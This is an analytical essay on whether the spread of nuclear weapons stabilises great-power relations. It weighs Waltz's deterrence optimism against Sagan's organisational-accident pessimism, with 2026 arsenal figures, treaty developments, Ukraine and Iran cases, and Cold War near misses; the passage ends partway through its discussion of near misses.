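# Does the spread of catastrophic weapons stabilise relations between great powers?

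## What the question asks and how deterrence works

A catastrophic weapon is one that can kill very large numbers of people, or cripple a society, in one or a few uses. Nuclear weapons are the main example, and nearly all the evidence concerns them. Since 1945 scholars of international relations have argued about what happens when more states acquire such weapons. Some, most famously the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, expect the weapons to make each state that has them more cautious, so they expect caution to spread as more states acquire them. Others expect each additional state with the weapons to create new ways for a catastrophe to start. A smaller group thinks the weapons have mattered much less than either camp supposes.

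The great powers have not fought a full-scale war with one another since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. (American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but that war was confined, though large, and China did not yet have the bomb.) Even if nuclear weapons deserve the credit, most governments oppose their spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear arms promise not to acquire them, has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on preventing proliferation, the spread of the weapons to actors that do not have them, according to The Korea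 Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Perhaps governments are being inconsistent, or selfish, since a strong state loses freedom of action whenever a weaker one gains the means to deter it. Or perhaps they worry about something other than war between great powers.

### What "stabilise" can mean

"Stabilise" can refer to at least three claims. Wider possession might make wars between great powers rarer. It might lower the chance that anybody uses a catastrophic weapon, in war or by accident. Or it might reduce expected destruction, which is the sum of each possible outcome's death toll multiplied by its probability. People switch between these claims, sometimes within a paragraph, but a gain on one can come with a loss on the others.

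Suppose, using invented numbers, that when few countries have nuclear weapons, the great powers have a 1 per cent chance of going to war in any year, and 5 per cent of those wars turn nuclear. A war kills 10 million people if it stays conventional and 500 million if it turns nuclear. Suppose also that when the weapons spread, the yearly chance of war falls to 0.25 per cent, but 40 per cent of wars turn nuclear because more of the countries fighting have nuclear weapons.

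| | Few possessors | Wider possession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of great-power war, per year | 1% | 0.25% |
| Share of those wars that turn nuclear | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of nuclear use, per year | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths, per year | 345,000 | 515,000 |

The last row is the chance of war multiplied by the average death toll: 0.01 × (0.95 × 10 million + 0.05 × 500 million) on the left, and the same calculation with the new figures on the right. The spread of these weapons doubles the chance of nuclear use and raises expected deaths by half, yet it would look like a success to anyone who counted only the number of wars.

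These results depend on the 40 per cent figure. If the share were below 20 per cent, wider possession would do better on all three counts. At 23 per cent the results are mixed again. Nuclear use is slightly more likely than before, but expected deaths fall to about 307,000 a year because the deaths avoided in conventional wars outweigh the added deaths from nuclear use. So to judge wider possession, one needs to know how much more likely each remaining war is to go nuclear, as well as how much rarer war becomes.

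History is of little help in estimating that second quantity. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. A run that long would have a probability of 96 per cent if the yearly chance of use were 0.05 per cent, and 92 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The record is about equally consistent with both rates, which is one reason why so much of the debate relies on theory.

Officials, like scholars, use "strategic stability" inconsistently. In Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton reports three uses of the term listed by Edward Warner, an American representative at arms-control talks with Russia. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A wider one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest is a world of peaceful and harmonious relations. Acton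 compares the Russian government's use of the phrase to "diplomatic spackling paste".

### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected harm to the actor greater than its expected gain. Suppose an attacker has a chance q of winning something it values at G, and the victim has a chance r of retaliating and doing the attacker harm C. The attack is no longer worthwhile when rC is greater than qG.

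A defender can change either side of that inequality. Troops on the border and good air defences lower q, which strategists call deterrence by denial. A threat to destroy the attacker's cities raises rC without physically blocking the attack, which is called deterrence by punishment.

Nuclear weapons are well suited to deterrence by punishment. Defences against a large missile attack let some missiles through, and a single one can destroy a city. The harm is also so much greater than the value of most prizes that even a tiny chance of retaliation can deter an attack. If retaliation would harm the attacker a thousand times as much as victory would benefit it, then any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand outweighs even a certain victory. The harm from conventional retaliation rarely exceeds the value of the prize by so much.

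But r depends on more than possessing a warhead. It also depends on whether the victim's weapons survive the attack, and on whether the attacker believes the victim would fire them even when doing so could no longer save anything. Extended deterrence, in which a possessor promises to use its weapons to protect an ally, is even harder to believe because the possessor would be risking its own cities for another country's.

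A first strike usually means an opening nuclear attack on the other side's nuclear forces. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with catastrophic force. Mutual assured destruction exists when two rivals both have a secure second strike, so a nuclear war between them would ruin both, whoever started it.

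This took a while to work out. Michael Gerson's history, also in Colby and Gerson, begins with two books from 1946. Bernard Brodie saw the bomb as a threat to cities and thought surprise would be of little use, since the victim could retaliate in kind. William Borden expected the belligerents to attack each other's nuclear forces first, so surprise might decide the war. American officials in the early 1950s shared Borden's worry, even though the United States had 1,169 bombs in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120. NSC-68, an influential government paper of the period, warned that two large atomic arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war".

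The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to the same volume, dates the change to 1957, when a government committee recognised that the American retaliatory force might not survive an attack. Albert Wohlstetter's essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* then gave strategists their vocabulary, in which a balance, like an equilibrium in physics, is delicate if a small disturbance destroys it and stable if it recovers. To protect its forces, the United States kept some bombers in the air at all times, gave up missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put others in hardened silos and submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators he was pleased that the Soviet Union was protecting its forces too, because a Soviet government that did not fear a disarming attack would have no reason to strike early.

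Soviet planners may never have shared this outlook. David Yost, whom Acton quotes at length, points to evidence that Moscow rejected mutual destruction as a goal and prepared to fight a nuclear war. Acton accepts much of this evidence but argues that if a rival plans to pre-empt, it is especially important not to make it think an attack is coming. That seems right. Mutual assured destruction describes the result of a nuclear war, and it can restrain even a government that dislikes the idea, as long as that government believes it would happen.

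### Crises and arms races

Suppose a leader in a confrontation thinks there is a probability p that the rival is about to launch. If the leader waits and the attack comes, the loss is L. Striking first leads to a smaller loss, S, from the part of the rival's force that survives and fires back. Striking first looks better once p is greater than S/L. If both forces can survive an attack, S is nearly as large as L, so a leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first looked better. But if striking first would cut the loss to a tenth, any probability above one in ten is enough. The rival is making the same calculation, and each side knows the other is making it. Schelling called the result the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

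The model is crude because it leaves out what the two sides are quarrelling about, but it captures what strategists mean by crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability is the longer-term counterpart, in which neither side feels driven to enlarge or improve its arsenal for fear that the other would gain by striking first in a future crisis.

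Acton treats the two as the same fear acted on over different timescales. A frightened state can launch its weapons within minutes or days, raise its alert level within hours or days, move weapons it already has over months, or build more over years. China raised its alert level in October 1969, when its defence minister thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, seemingly in part because he had learned early in 1962 that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer.

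Technology changes these incentives. Many missiles now carry several warheads, known as MIRVs, that can each hit a different target. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that one such missile can threaten the missiles in up to ten silos. A side that fears losing ten missiles to one has a reason to fire early. For decades, Russia and the United States have given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert, and China is now developing a similar posture.

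Crisis stability is narrower than any of the three meanings of "stabilise", and measures that improve it can increase other risks. Sending mobile missiles out of their bases makes them harder to destroy but also raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Some strategists also worry about too much stability, which the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote "could make the world safe for coercion and violence". This is a version of the stability-instability paradox, the claim that safety from all-out war makes smaller conflicts between countries with these weapons more likely.

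### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with 9,745 in military stockpiles and the rest awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
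| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for military use grew by about 130 in a year. No state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, so this growth is in existing arsenals. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

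New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, it held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China refuses to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The three leaders announced no arms-control talks at Shenzhen. The treaty's end also stopped the data exchanges between the United States and Russia that Kristensen and Korda had used to check their estimates.

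Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspection of their civil nuclear industry. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) also promise to pursue disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

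In May 2026 the NPT's five-yearly review ended without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a habit of letting one regional dispute block the whole document, this time over Iran. The conference president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", though Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) also records general support for the treaty among its members. The treaty's obligations still apply, but the failure suggests that members would find it hard to tighten the rules if another state tried to build nuclear weapons.

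### The spread that forecasters expected

Nine states have nuclear weapons, a surprisingly small number compared with early forecasts. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, reviewed those forecasts for the magazine Asterisk. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, observed that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study from McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

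Of the eight, only China and Israel had done so by that date. India tested a device in 1974. South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any, though all four had the industry to do so. After the Indian test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow, and again most of them did not.

The forecasters had assumed that states would build nuclear weapons as soon as they had the technology. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, instead emphasises states' choices. American and Soviet protection made a national bomb less useful to allies, export controls made it slower and more expensive to build, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made it riskier to try. A norm against acquiring the weapons also developed over time. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, since they arrived together.

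So few states have had nuclear weapons that both optimists and pessimists about proliferation lack evidence. Predictions about how twenty or thirty nuclear states would behave extrapolate from a world that has never had many more than nine. Those nine were either great powers or states that wanted the bomb badly enough to make large sacrifices for it, so their conduct may be a poor guide to what Sweden or Japan would have done with one.

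About two dozen countries still have some nuclear latency, meaning facilities and skills that would let them build a weapon sooner. The American security guarantee, one of the things that kept them from building one, also looks less reliable than it did. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces in defence of Europe, a step that Kristensen and Korda connect with doubts about whether the guarantee will last.

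## The case that wider possession makes states cautious

Kenneth Waltz would have expected any of those two dozen countries that built nuclear weapons to become more careful, and their enemies too. Waltz (1981) made this argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. He found it odd that so many people expected an unhappy nuclear future when the nuclear past had been peaceful. By his count, seven states had the bomb and none had used it against another, though several were bitter enemies.

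Waltz attributed this partly to the weapons and partly to bipolarity, a world with just two great powers, in which each knows whom it has to watch. He thought a state needed much more than a bomb to become a great power, so he expected bipolarity to survive the spread of the weapons. The Soviet Union's collapse ten years later ended bipolarity, so anyone who repeats his argument today has to rest it on the weapons alone.

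### Why leaders start wars

Waltz starts with conventional war. Leaders go to war when they expect to win without heavy losses, or at least expect defeat to be bearable. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory over Russia, and never properly worked out what they wanted Russia to do. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each thought the two sides evenly matched. Japan's plan in 1941 relied on luck, because it would work only if Germany beat the Soviet Union and the Americans tired of fighting after a year or two. Sane leaders took these risks because the result of a conventional war is hard to predict, so they could hope to win, and because defeat usually comes slowly and the country survives it.

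The consequences of attacking a nuclear-armed state are much easier for a leader to predict than those of a conventional war. Morale, generalship and the loyalty of allies hardly matter if the other side can deliver a few warheads, and neither does it matter much whether the loss would be two cities or ten. Waltz thinks leaders are less willing to gamble when they are unsure whether their country will survive a nuclear war than when they are unsure of winning a conventional one.

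In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book, Thomas Schelling distinguishes the power to seize things by force from the power to hurt. For most of history, an army had to win before it could do its worst to the enemy's people. The Germans in the First World War could not get at French civilians in their millions until they had broken the Allied lines. A government that trusted its army could therefore feel that its cities were fairly safe. A strong army no longer offers that safety, because missiles can fly over it. Schelling writes that "victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy", so a state can ruin its opponent even while losing on the battlefield.

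Schelling thought nuclear weapons changed the order and speed of events in war, rather than the scale of killing that was possible. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could have wiped out its population without nuclear weapons, given the will and enough time. He also required that the weapons be able to survive a surprise attack, a condition Waltz's argument depends on. Without it, two nuclear powers are like gunfighters in a Western, who can each kill the other, though usually only the slower one dies.

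### How small a chance is enough

Suppose an attack would certainly win a leader a prize worth 10, but the leader would lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated with catastrophic weapons. At a 1 per cent chance of retaliation, the expected loss equals the gain, and at any higher chance the leader loses on average. If retaliation were conventional and the loss only 20, the same leader would attack at any chance below 50 per cent.

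Large mistakes about the loss from retaliation do little to change the nuclear result. If the loss would be 500, the threshold rises to 2 per cent, and if it would be 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. In either case, the leader would need to be nearly certain of escaping retaliation. This is what Waltz means when he writes that nuclear weapons make miscalculation difficult.

The same reasoning answers the doubt about whether a victim would fire once retaliation could no longer save anything. Waltz says that people who worry about this should consider the attacker's decision rather than the victim's. Suppose the attacker is 95 per cent sure of destroying every weapon in a first strike, and thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the victim would use any that survived. The chance of retaliation is then 2.5 per cent, and the expected loss is 25, for a prize worth 10. The attacker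 would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of total success for the attack to be worthwhile. In 1962 the American air force's Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee the rest.

The numbers here are invented, and Waltz would probably have disliked them. He quotes the political scientist Patrick Morgan as saying that anyone who tries to compute the cost of a nuclear war has missed the point. In Waltz's account, leaders are frightened and don't calculate expected values. But the arithmetic shows that the argument assumes a leader will take a 1 per cent chance of disaster seriously and not treat it as zero.

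### Why weak states gain most

Waltz expects weak states to be more careful with nuclear weapons than strong states, and to find deterrence easier, though many people who fear the spread of these weapons fear it most in poor and unstable countries. A small state protects only itself, so it avoids the difficulties of trying to deter attacks on allies. It could lose a conventional war within days, so its threat to use any nuclear weapons it had would be easy to believe. A state also usually cares more about its own land than an invader does.

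This protection covers only land that clearly belongs to the state. Waltz thought Israel's weapons could not protect the territories it occupied, because nobody would believe it would accept its own destruction to keep them.

He also expected weak states to save money. An army built for fighting has to keep up with the enemy's army, but a deterrent force only has to be able to do enough damage to deter an attack, and any warheads beyond that are useless. A state that can deter an invasion also has less need of extra territory as a buffer, which removes one old reason for starting wars. He suggested that Pakistan could build a bomb instead of running a ruinous conventional arms race with India.

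Later events have weakened this part of Waltz's argument. Pakistan now has nearly as many warheads as India, and it still keeps a large army. China, one of his examples of a state with no interest in a nuclear arms race, has more warheads than any country except Russia and the United States. Governments have evidently wanted larger forces than they would need by Waltz's reasoning. This suggests that states don't reason about nuclear weapons quite as he expected, though it doesn't show that the weapons fail to deter.

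Waltz is franker than many of his followers about what "stabilise" means. He expects fewer wars, but accepts that the spread of the weapons could make some local wars far more destructive, and that a small state may one day fire one. If that happened "the world will not end", he writes, because the great powers would have every reason to stay out. He also considers whether frequent but less destructive wars might be preferable, and replies that the great powers lost that choice when the United States built the bomb. He is right about the great powers, but states without the bomb, such as Sweden and Japan, still have that choice.

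Waltz also expects any nuclear war to stop early, because a few warheads would make everyone cautious. The hypothetical comparison of few and many possessors depended on how many of the remaining wars go nuclear and how far those wars escalate. Waltz needs both to stay low, but he can support that only with reasoning, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes.

### What a force needs, and why speed matters

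Waltz lists three requirements that a nuclear force must meet to deter. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And the state must prevent anyone from setting off the weapons by accident or without authority. Waltz deals separately with preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining the weapons.

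Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, his best-known reply to Waltz, regroups this material into the three requirements that people now usually discuss:

1. No state launches a preventive attack while a rival is still building its force.
2. Each side has a force that can survive an attack and retaliate.
3. Each side keeps its weapons safe from accidental and unauthorised use.

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tests all three against the record and finds it much less comforting than Waltz does.

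Waltz distinguishes preventive attacks early in a weapons programme from those made later. Early on, an attacker need not fear a nuclear reply, but it will have to keep bombing or occupy the territory unless it destroys the country's capacity to start again. Later, it can't be sure that the target has no finished bombs. He thought that Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor had only made Arab governments keener on getting the weapons. Warheads are also small and easy to move, which helps them survive an attack. A poor state could deploy ten real ones and ten dummies, and its enemies would not know which were real.

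He treats accidents less thoroughly. New possessors have every incentive to look after their weapons, he says, and the older ones all got through a period when their forces were crude. But a government can badly want safe weapons and still not have them. The arithmetic that makes deterrence look easy also makes a small risk of accident serious. If the resulting war would mean a loss of 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of starting it by mistake is an expected loss of 10, the same as losing the whole prize.

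Waltz prefers the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to both no spread and rapid spread, and he says outright that his argument does not support rapid spread. People who cite him for "more may be better" tend to omit this. He imagined a world that would "someday" have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states, and said that a doubling from seven during the 1980s would surprise him. He argues that quick changes can be destabilising, while slow ones give states time to learn to live with the weapons and understand the limits they place on behaviour.

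His account of preventive attack suggests a fuller reason, though he doesn't spell it out. For some years, each new possessor's force is small, perhaps easy to destroy, and alarming to its neighbours. If states acquire the weapons one at a time, the others can watch and adjust, but if five in one region acquire them together, each has to judge four half-built forces at once, and in many more pairs one side might think it has a last chance to strike.

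Waltz never reconciles his claim that anybody can see what a nuclear war would mean with his claim that states need time to learn caution. If the danger is that obvious, states should become careful at once. If caution does take learning, the first years after a state gets the bomb are more dangerous than the rest of his paper implies. The second possibility seems more likely, and it means that his conclusions don't apply to a period in which the number of nuclear-armed states rises quickly.

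### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left almost 4,000 nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The short-range ones had gone to Russia by May 1992, leaving 1,656 warheads for intercontinental missiles and bombers. The American government wanted Russia to have those as well, but Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, urged it to let Ukraine keep them.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, expected Russia and Ukraine to fall out. They shared a long, open border and an ugly history, and they were already quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Russia was about three times as powerful, judging by population and output, so he thought Ukraine's army would eventually lose. He didn't believe any Western country would offer a serious guarantee, so he saw nuclear weapons as Ukraine's only remaining way to deter Russia.

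Mearsheimer checked whether Ukraine's nuclear force could survive a surprise attack. If the attack destroyed all of Ukraine's bombers and 90 per cent of its 176 long-range missiles, 18 missiles carrying 128 warheads would remain. If only a tenth of those warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities. But Ukraine didn't yet control these weapons. By Mearsheimer's own account it probably could not launch them, though it was developing a command system that might let it do so. Russia would therefore have had a reason to attack before the system was ready. Mearsheimer replied that the Russians could never be sure of escaping without a few warheads landing on them.

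Mearsheimer was more selective than Waltz about which states should have nuclear weapons. He wanted Germany and Ukraine to have secure arsenals and Europe's smaller countries to have none. He thought the smaller countries might not be able to afford forces that would survive an attack, and that more nuclear states would mean more chances of accident, theft or irrational use. The disagreement matters because, if hiding a few warheads is harder than Waltz supposed, enemies would be tempted to attack the weapons of the weak states he expected to gain most.

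Mearsheimer also wrongly called a nuclear Ukraine inevitable. Ukraine gave up the arsenal in return for security assurances, which Russia broke by annexing Crimea and fuelling a war in the east. Budjeryn (2016) recounts this familiar story in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* but warns that it leaves out important facts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, some Ukrainian leaders had worried that Moscow's central control of the weapons would hold back their drive for independence. Sinovets and Budjeryn, using Ukrainian and American archives, describe how Ukraine claimed rightful "ownership" of the weapons and how American leaders interpreted this claim as a wish to deter Russia.

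Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 strongly supports his warning about Moscow. It also showed that he had underestimated Ukraine's army, which drove the Russians back from Kyiv, and how much help Western governments would send. It is harder to say whether a Ukrainian deterrent would have prevented the war, because Ukraine would first have had to take control of the weapons while Russia watched, and that might have started a war in the 1990s.

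### Iran

Three decades after his original paper, Waltz was still making the same argument. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, Waltz (2012) described an Iranian weapon as probably the best way out of the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme. Israel had been the only nuclear state in the Middle East for some forty years, and it had bombed Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 to remain so. He thought this imbalance was the main cause of the crisis. He expected Israel and Iran to deter each other once Iran had a bomb, and the crisis to fade.

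He doubted that Iran could get the same benefit by stopping just short of a weapon. He expected Israel to fear a potential Iranian bomb less than an actual one, and so to continue its sabotage and assassinations. Events since then fit this fairly well. Iran did not build a bomb, Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States went to war with it in 2026. But these attacks fit poorly with his earlier view that preventive strikes would achieve too little to be worth the trouble.

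Waltz argued that a bomb would not make Iran bolder, because new possessors feel more exposed when their weapons make them a target for the major powers. He said that China became much less bellicose after its first test in 1964, and that India and Pakistan had also grown more cautious. The Chinese example is weaker than he suggests, since Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol in 1969. In *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz 2012), a later exchange with the political scientist Colin Kahl, Waltz accepted that stability might come with more low-level conflict, and thought the trade worthwhile. By then, his claim covered only large wars.

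### Leaders who might not care

The most common objection to this argument is that some ruler will be mad, fanatical or reckless. Waltz replies that for deterrence to work, rulers need not be rational, only "sensitive to costs", a phrase he takes from the Israeli scholar Shai Feldman. Waltz's examples in 1981 were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who both sounded wild but backed away from real danger. Amin stopped goading Britain when it seemed British troops might come. Gaddafi traded air raids with Egypt in 1977, then let other Arab leaders mediate. In 2012 Waltz cited Iran's "perfectly sane ayatollahs", who had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz but did not try to when faced with a European oil embargo.

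These examples are flawed because Amin and Gaddafi had no nuclear weapons and feared a stronger country's conventional forces. A bomb is supposed to remove that fear. Their caution shows that they wanted to stay in power, but we can't infer from it how they would have behaved once Britain or Egypt had reason to fear them.

Waltz argues that even Hitler calculated realistically from 1936 to 1939, and that the prospect of losing German cities would almost certainly have stopped him. He concedes that it is easy to imagine Hitler in 1945 firing any nuclear weapons he had, whatever happened to Germany. But he thinks nobody would have obeyed, and points out that Hitler apparently ordered the use of gas early that year and got no response. He also argues that no enemy would push a nuclear-armed state so close to total defeat.

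Waltz's position is weakest when a leader expects to lose power, and probably his life, unless he attacks. If the leader in the earlier example, whose prize was worth 10, now values survival at 500 and thinks a strike would secure it, he will attack at any chance of retaliation below 50 per cent. If he expects to die anyway, retaliation may not threaten anything he still cares about. Foreign enemies can choose not to put a leader in this position, but they can't always stop his own people from doing so. Waltz calls it silly to think that the Soviet Union would have attacked America because of a revolt at home, since the attack couldn't have saved the regime. He is probably right about the Soviet Union, but his argument assumes that a ruler is thinking clearly enough to see that an attack wouldn't save him, and Waltz had promised not to rely on that assumption.

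Disobedient generals may not be much of a safeguard either. Schelling observed that nuclear weapons can compress a war into hours and leave the decision to very few people, so fewer people could refuse an order and they would have less time to do it.

Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington security think tank, complained in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) that the debate is unfair to Waltz, who has to be right every time while Sagan has to be right only once. Krepon overstates the problem a little, since Waltz admits that somebody may use a weapon one day. But Waltz's argument covers only wars that a leader chooses to start. Fear of the consequences can't restrain anyone who launches because a false alarm has convinced them that the other side has already fired.

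## The case that wider possession makes catastrophe more likely

In *More Will Be Worse*, Scott Sagan argues against Waltz that armed services and government agencies run nuclear arsenals, and that large organisations often do things nobody at the top would choose. He doesn't claim that the leaders of new nuclear states will be mad, or even unusually reckless. Waltz works out what a sensible state ought to do with its weapons, and Sagan thinks he mistakes this for a prediction of what states will do.

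Sagan takes two ideas from organisation theory, the study of how firms, agencies and armies behave. The first, bounded rationality, is that a large organisation can't think through every decision afresh, so its members follow routines, look for trouble where they have found it before, and settle for the first option that seems good enough. The second is that the parts of an organisation compete. Missile crews, headquarters staff and rival services all want money, independence and promotion, and their interests may differ from the country's.

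He tests these ideas mainly on the United States, partly because it has released the most evidence. He also considers it a hard test, since American forces were professional and under firm civilian control. If things went wrong there, he expects them to go worse in a country where the army runs the government.

### Three requirements, tested on real armies

Waltz's first requirement is that nobody launches a preventive attack. Sagan finds that senior American officers kept recommending such an attack on the Soviet Union for years after President Truman had ruled it out, and that civilians stopped them. Some new nuclear states may have no civilian leaders strong enough to stop their officers.

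The second requirement is a force that can survive an attack. Waltz thinks any state will manage this, because no government wants a force that an enemy could destroy. But in the 1950s the American bomber command planned to move its aircraft, in a crisis, to overseas bases that the Soviet Union could easily hit. Air force rules increased the danger by putting the buildings on each base close together to save money on pipes and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation spotted the danger, and had to appeal to the bomber command's superiors to get the plans changed. Missile submarines became the safest part of the American force, but the navy's leaders had been reluctant to pay for them because they preferred to spend the money on traditional ships.

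Hiding weapons is also harder than it sounds, because people who build things the same way every time are easy to spot. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their air-defence batteries in the pattern they used at home, and American photo analysts recognised it. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine found the cable and tapped it. Sagan (2001) reports in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that Pakistani road crews made a similar mistake when they built unusually wide bends outside the garages where the army kept its secret missiles. The poor state in Waltz's example, with ten real warheads and ten dummies, would have to keep details like these from revealing which warheads were real.

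The United States, the Soviet Union and China all eventually built survivable forces. China took from 1964 until the early 1980s, and nobody attacked it in the meantime. So this part of Sagan's evidence shows that states can be slow to build survivable forces, and that delay matters most if several states acquire weapons at once.

### Why accidents can be normal

Sagan's argument about the third requirement, preventing accidents and unauthorised use, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in any system with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little chance to stop the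 sequence.

People can manage a complex system if it is slow enough for them to work out what has gone wrong, or a fast one if it is simple enough for them to foresee most of the ways it might fail. When a system is both complex and fast, two small faults can combine in a way nobody imagined, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may still be rare.

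A large nuclear force links thousands of sensors, computers, weapons and people. A government that wants to be able to fire before enemy missiles land has only minutes to decide whether to do so.

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding backups, but backups also make a system more complex. In the 1960s the American bomber command worried that if its warning radar at Thule in Greenland stopped transmitting, it could not tell a communications failure from a Soviet attack. Sensors at the base would report a nuclear explosion, and the command also kept a B-52 bomber armed with nuclear weapons circling overhead to look. Sagan found no sign that anyone had considered what would happen if the bomber crashed and one of its weapons exploded, which would have looked exactly like a Soviet attack. A B-52 did crash near Thule in January 1968, though without a nuclear explosion.

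Sagan adds internal politics to Perrow's theory. Commanders find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators learn to keep quiet. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers at Malmstrom air base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators came afterwards, someone altered the evidence. At Vandenberg air base in California, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled, apparently without considering how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch.

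### How close the near misses came

The best-known near miss took place on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet submarine B-59 had to surface near Cuba to charge its batteries, with American ships and aircraft all around it. It carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, translated the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on the submarine. He recalled searchlights, cannon fire and planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead.

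The captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up half-blinded and apparently concluded that war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the man in charge of it.

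That version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine. Men from B-59 support parts of it, though none of them saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, and his account mentions no such order. He avoided the word "nuclear" except when referring to a journalist's headline, and he plainly thought the story was an attempt to discredit the navy. But he did say that a captain who dived at once would have believed he was at war. So it seems very likely that the danger was real, even if nobody can be sure what Savitsky said.

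On 9 November 1979, software that staff were using to simulate an attack for a test got into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and screens showed a huge Soviet launch. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the president's flying command post took off without the president aboard. The alarm ended because the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles were working normally and had detected nothing.

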